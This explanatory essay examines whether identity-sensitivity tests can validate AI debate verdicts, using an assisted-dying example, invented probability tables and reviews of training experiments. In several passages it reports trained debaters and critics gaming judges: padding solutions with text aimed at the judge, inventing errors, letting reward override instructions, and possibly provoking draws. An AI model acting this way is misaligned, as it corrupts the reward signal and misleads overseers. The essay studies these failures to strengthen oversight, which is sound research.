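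More research does not always correct a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. The participants were given GPT-4's answers, which they could check online. After their research, they were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Judges who spend a month reading about the winning debater's case could likewise become more confident in a wrong verdict.

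To conclude that the verdict is correct, one must assume that the question has a right answer and that the judges don't share a bias that leads them away from it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the first assumption explicit by supposing that an AI system's output has a quality someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. That assumption is reasonable for computer code, but making it about assisted dying means taking a side in a philosophical dispute. Researchers can test the second assumption only on questions with known answers, by checking how often stable verdicts are right.

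The strongest conclusion is that such verdicts are fit to train AI systems on. The verdicts don't all have to be correct, because training uses thousands of them and can tolerate scattered errors. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used could solve only about two-thirds of the mathematics problems itself, yet the model trained by debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training with the answer key. Errors do more damage when a debater can learn to cause them. The conclusion therefore also requires that the verdicts stay about as good once the debaters have trained to win them, which only tests with trained debaters can support.

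Even good verdicts would not be enough to show that the resulting AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training had produced an honest system. A trustworthy reward signal is one of several premises, and the paper concludes that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### How much a pass should change confidence

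How much a pass should raise confidence in a verdict depends on how often correct and wrong verdicts pass. Suppose researchers know the right answers for 200 debates, and the judges got half of them right. Of the 100 correct verdicts, 90 pass an identity-sensitivity test. Of the 100 wrong verdicts, 60 pass, because many rest on mistakes that judges of every group make. Since 90 of the 150 passing verdicts are correct, a pass should raise confidence in one of these verdicts from 50% to 60%.

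If the debaters adapt until 85 of the 100 wrong verdicts pass the test, a pass should raise confidence in a verdict only from 50% to 51%.

| Invented figures: wrong verdicts that pass | Correct verdicts that pass | Total passes out of 200 | Chance that a verdict that passed is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 150 | 60% |
| 85 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 175 | 51% |
| 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 185 | 49% |

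The share of verdicts that pass rises from 75% to 87.5% as the debaters adapt. A researcher who tracked only that share would think the judges had improved, although they are no more accurate and a pass is now almost no evidence that a verdict is correct. In the last row, a pass is slight evidence against the verdict. This could happen if some correct verdicts depend on an informative cue, such as the name of a group with a record of publishing false figures, while wrong verdicts come from mistakes that everybody makes.

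How much confidence a pass justifies also depends on confidence before the test. If the judges are right 70% of the time, a pass raises confidence in their verdict to 78% with the original debaters and 71% with the adapted ones. Most of that confidence comes from the judges' record, which researchers can't measure on value questions.

Researchers could estimate the pass rates by running the same test on factual debates. Detective stories would work, since an experimenter can change the source of a piece of evidence and check the verdict against the solution. The rates for assisted dying might differ, but an estimate from a related task would be better than assuming that wrong verdicts usually fail the test.

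### Why the debaters' training matters

According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an experiment on debate should test whether the winning strategy is honest. With randomly chosen debaters, the honest side might win only because its opponents are bad at lying, and those opponents might learn to lie successfully with practice. Irving and Askell suggest training debaters against each other before measuring the judges, but admit that there might still be a better strategy nobody has found.

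The same problem affects identity-sensitivity tests. A debater that has never tried to appeal to a judge's politics may pass because it has not learned how. An experimenter who edits a transcript tries one or two appeals, whereas training tries many and reinforces those that win. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which rhetorical devices to use, and did not test whether debaters would learn such devices through training. Their 8.6-point effect also came from using the same devices on every judge, so a debater that could tailor its arguments to each judge might have a larger effect.

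Training can also teach debaters to win in ways the test doesn't detect. If a developer discards every verdict that fails, a debater who wins by naming a bishop gets no reward, but one who wins with a misleading statistic that persuades left-leaning and right-leaning judges alike keeps its reward. After enough training, most of the remaining wrong verdicts will be stable ones, even if the debater doesn't know about the test. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about AI-generated safety research. It argues that training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

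Adaptation can also help, because debate may amplify a judge's strengths as well as their biases. Irving and Askell infer from this that there may be a threshold of judging ability, above which better debaters make verdicts more accurate and below which they make them less accurate. They call the threshold an intuition that could mislead. The range between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

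In the assisted-dying debate, a judge could be above the threshold on how often doctors misjudge a prognosis but below it on how much weight to give a person's control over their own death. An identity-sensitivity test can't show which side of the threshold a judge is on, so two panels might both pass even if one would become more accurate as the debaters improve and the other less accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives some evidence about what a judge needs in order to benefit from debate. It tested pairings of stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on coding and logic problems. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points on a standard score. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the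 judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges checked far less often once a critic had spoken.

This only partly supports the idea of a threshold. The judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict where debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the coding problems alone and did not. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post by the same researchers updated in June 2026, instead describes the successful judges as above a capability threshold. Either description could fit the results, which cover five pairings on two kinds of task. On a value question, nobody can score whether the critic is better than the judge, but researchers can observe whether judges check the factual claims they hear.

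### What happens when debaters train against a judge

Training experiments have found both improvement and exploitation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained to win. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain. This supports the claim that training to win can improve judges' accuracy when the debater faces an opponent.

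In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model's reward kept rising without a critic while its answers got worse, and it increasingly filled its solutions with text aimed at the judge instead of the problem. With a critic limited to short replies, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

However, the critic did not always behave as the researchers wanted. They had instructed one version to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to attack. The reward overrode the instruction, and it might also override an instruction to avoid identity cues if using them won debates. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, critics also learned to invent errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solution's author reply made the verdicts more reliable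 again.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and others in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, yet the solutions still improved. A test of verdicts and a test of the trained system can therefore give different results. If developers care mainly about the system's answers after training, somewhat worse verdicts may be acceptable, but on a value question they can't check whether the answers have improved.

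None of these training experiments tested for identity effects, and the work by Kenton and colleagues covered only mathematics. They warn that debates about value judgements may go differently, because a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones when no objective answer limits what debaters can claim. It would therefore be a mistake to assume debaters adapt less on assisted dying than on mathematics.

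A pass therefore applies only to the debaters that took part in the test. Developers need to repeat the test as training continues, ideally including some factual debates to show whether wrong verdicts are passing more often. Irving and Askell point out that this is expensive, because changing the task may mean retraining the debaters before measuring the judges.

### What follows from a fail

In an earlier version of the example, 40 of 100 right-leaning judges said yes when a progressive institute ran the survey, compared with 55 when a conservative institute ran it. This failed test also supports some conclusions better than others.

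| Conclusion | What else must be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The label changed some verdicts | The difference is not due to chance | Random assignment, a comparison chosen in advance, and a repeat with new judges |
| The procedure lets an irrelevant feature affect verdicts | The label gives judges no good reason to change their minds | Independent evidence that the two institutes are equally reliable |
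| Some of the verdicts are wrong | The same answer is right in both versions | An argument about the question, since the verdicts can't show this |
| Yes is the wrong answer | The version that favoured yes misled the judges | A separate reason to trust the other version |
| Nobody should use debate for this question | The effect survives attempts to fix it, and other methods do better | Tests of revised debates and of the alternatives |

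The first two conclusions are about the procedure, and an experimenter can often support them. If one answer is right for everyone, a failed test also sets a minimum error rate, but the experimenter has no reason to prefer one institute's version to the other's. Both could be more misleading than a version that leaves out the name.

A researcher who doesn't know whether failed verdicts are mostly wrong should stop relying on a verdict that fails, but should not reverse it. The earlier figures assume that failed verdicts are mostly wrong. If 10 of 100 correct verdicts and 40 of 100 wrong ones fail, a fail should reduce confidence in a verdict from 50% to 20%. On a question with two possible answers, the rejected answer would then be 80% likely to be right. The assumption might be true if the experimenter took a debate full of misleading cues and removed them, but it would not be true of two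 labels that mislead equally often in opposite directions.

Whether a failed test matters for training also depends on how verdicts become rewards. If 80% of judges say yes with one label and 65% with the other, the debater for yes wins either way, and would get the same reward from a developer who rewards only the winner. If the reward is the share of votes, as in the training by Kenton and colleagues, the label would change it from 0.80 to 0.65. A debater could then get a higher reward because of the label, even when the label doesn't change who wins.

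### Rejecting, comparing and flagging

An identity-sensitivity test is best used to reject a protocol, or set of rules for debating and judging, that clearly fails. Irving and Askell argue that a negative result may be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect alignment to become harder as AI systems grow more capable. An early failure also leaves time to try something else.

Developers could misuse the test by trying one protocol after another until one passes. If ten protocols each had a real identity effect of 10 points, about seven would pass with 100 judges a side, because the sample is too small to detect the effect reliably. Rejecting debate means choosing an alternative, and a single AI adviser or ordinary human ratings might be even more sensitive to identity, so the developer should give them the same test.

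Researchers can also use these tests to compare protocols, for instance to find out whether judges are less sensitive to labels when they can question the debaters. But a protocol can reduce the identity effect by making judges ignore useful information, so a comparison should include accuracy on factual questions. A test of identity cues alone could not have shown the gain that Carro and colleagues found, for example. Human judges in their study improved from 45.8% to 65.3% when a group combined its verdicts through a weighted vote, slightly more than the gain for individual judges.

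A comparison between debate protocols may also change once training starts. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a longer debate, which would favour a short protocol with less room for appeals to identity, but they did not train the debaters. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an extra reply made little difference with the normal judge but helped considerably with a weakened judge. A developer who had dropped the reply after testing untrained debaters might have lost that benefit.

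The third use is to flag questions on which the AI system should not simply adopt the verdict. Irving and Askell describe giving up on some questions as their most powerful intervention. If people are poor judges of a certain type of question, developers can train the system to express uncertainty or leave the decision to further human deliberation. A large identity effect in the assisted-dying debate would be a reason to do this, even if nobody knows which answer is right.

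Inaction is not always possible, though Irving and Askell hope it is usually a safe fallback. They give the example of a driver whose brakes fail and who must immediately steer left or right around an obstacle. A dying patient cannot wait for long deliberation either. Instead of declining to answer, the system could set out the arguments and explain where the judges disagreed, though debaters could influence that description too.

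Flagging also misses any question on which all the groups share a mistake, and those may be the questions that most need deliberation. It could also change how debaters behave. If a flagged debate has no winner, a debater about to lose might turn the loss into a draw by provoking an identity effect, for example by naming a divisive politician. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws worked no better than training without a critic. They don't report that debaters sought draws deliberately, but a developer who plans to discard flagged debates should check for this.

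### Useful evidence or false assurance

The main argument for running these tests is that they can show, even without an answer key, that swapping an institute's name changes the winner. AISI's research agenda lists a closely related gap. Methods for supervising advanced AI depend on small changes in the input not producing drastically different results, and changing an identity cue is one such change. AISI calls for experiments with people because it may not be possible to prove that this condition holds.

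The tests also cost little to run when the judges are AI models, so a developer can repeat them during training. A sudden rise in the identity effect would be a warning that the debaters had found something to exploit, when training might seem to be going well from the reward alone.

The argument against identity-sensitivity tests is that people may trust a pass too much. Irving and Askell say they worry most that such experiments will show a method working when it doesn't. A developer might report that its judges had passed a test for political bias, and readers might conclude that the verdicts were fair or even correct. Each further pass would strengthen that impression, although the tests may all miss the same errors.

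Suppose a verdict passes five tests, and a correct verdict is 1.5 times as likely as a wrong one to pass each of them. If the tests are independent, confidence should rise from 50% to about 88%. If every verdict that passes one test also passes the others, it should rise only to 60%. Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes about such overlap could seriously mislead people who assess the safety of advanced AI, even when every piece of evidence is sound. Identity-sensitivity tests overlap a lot, since none of them can detect a bias that all the tested groups share.

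Whether the tests do more good than harm depends largely on what developers do with the results. If a developer has decided in advance to stop training when the effect exceeds 5 points, a failed test can prevent a mistake. If the developer would continue regardless, the test can only make the system look safer. Reporting the exact result would also help. In the survey example, the developer could say that changing the institute's name shifted the verdicts of 400 judges by no more than about 8 points, and state how much training the debaters had received.
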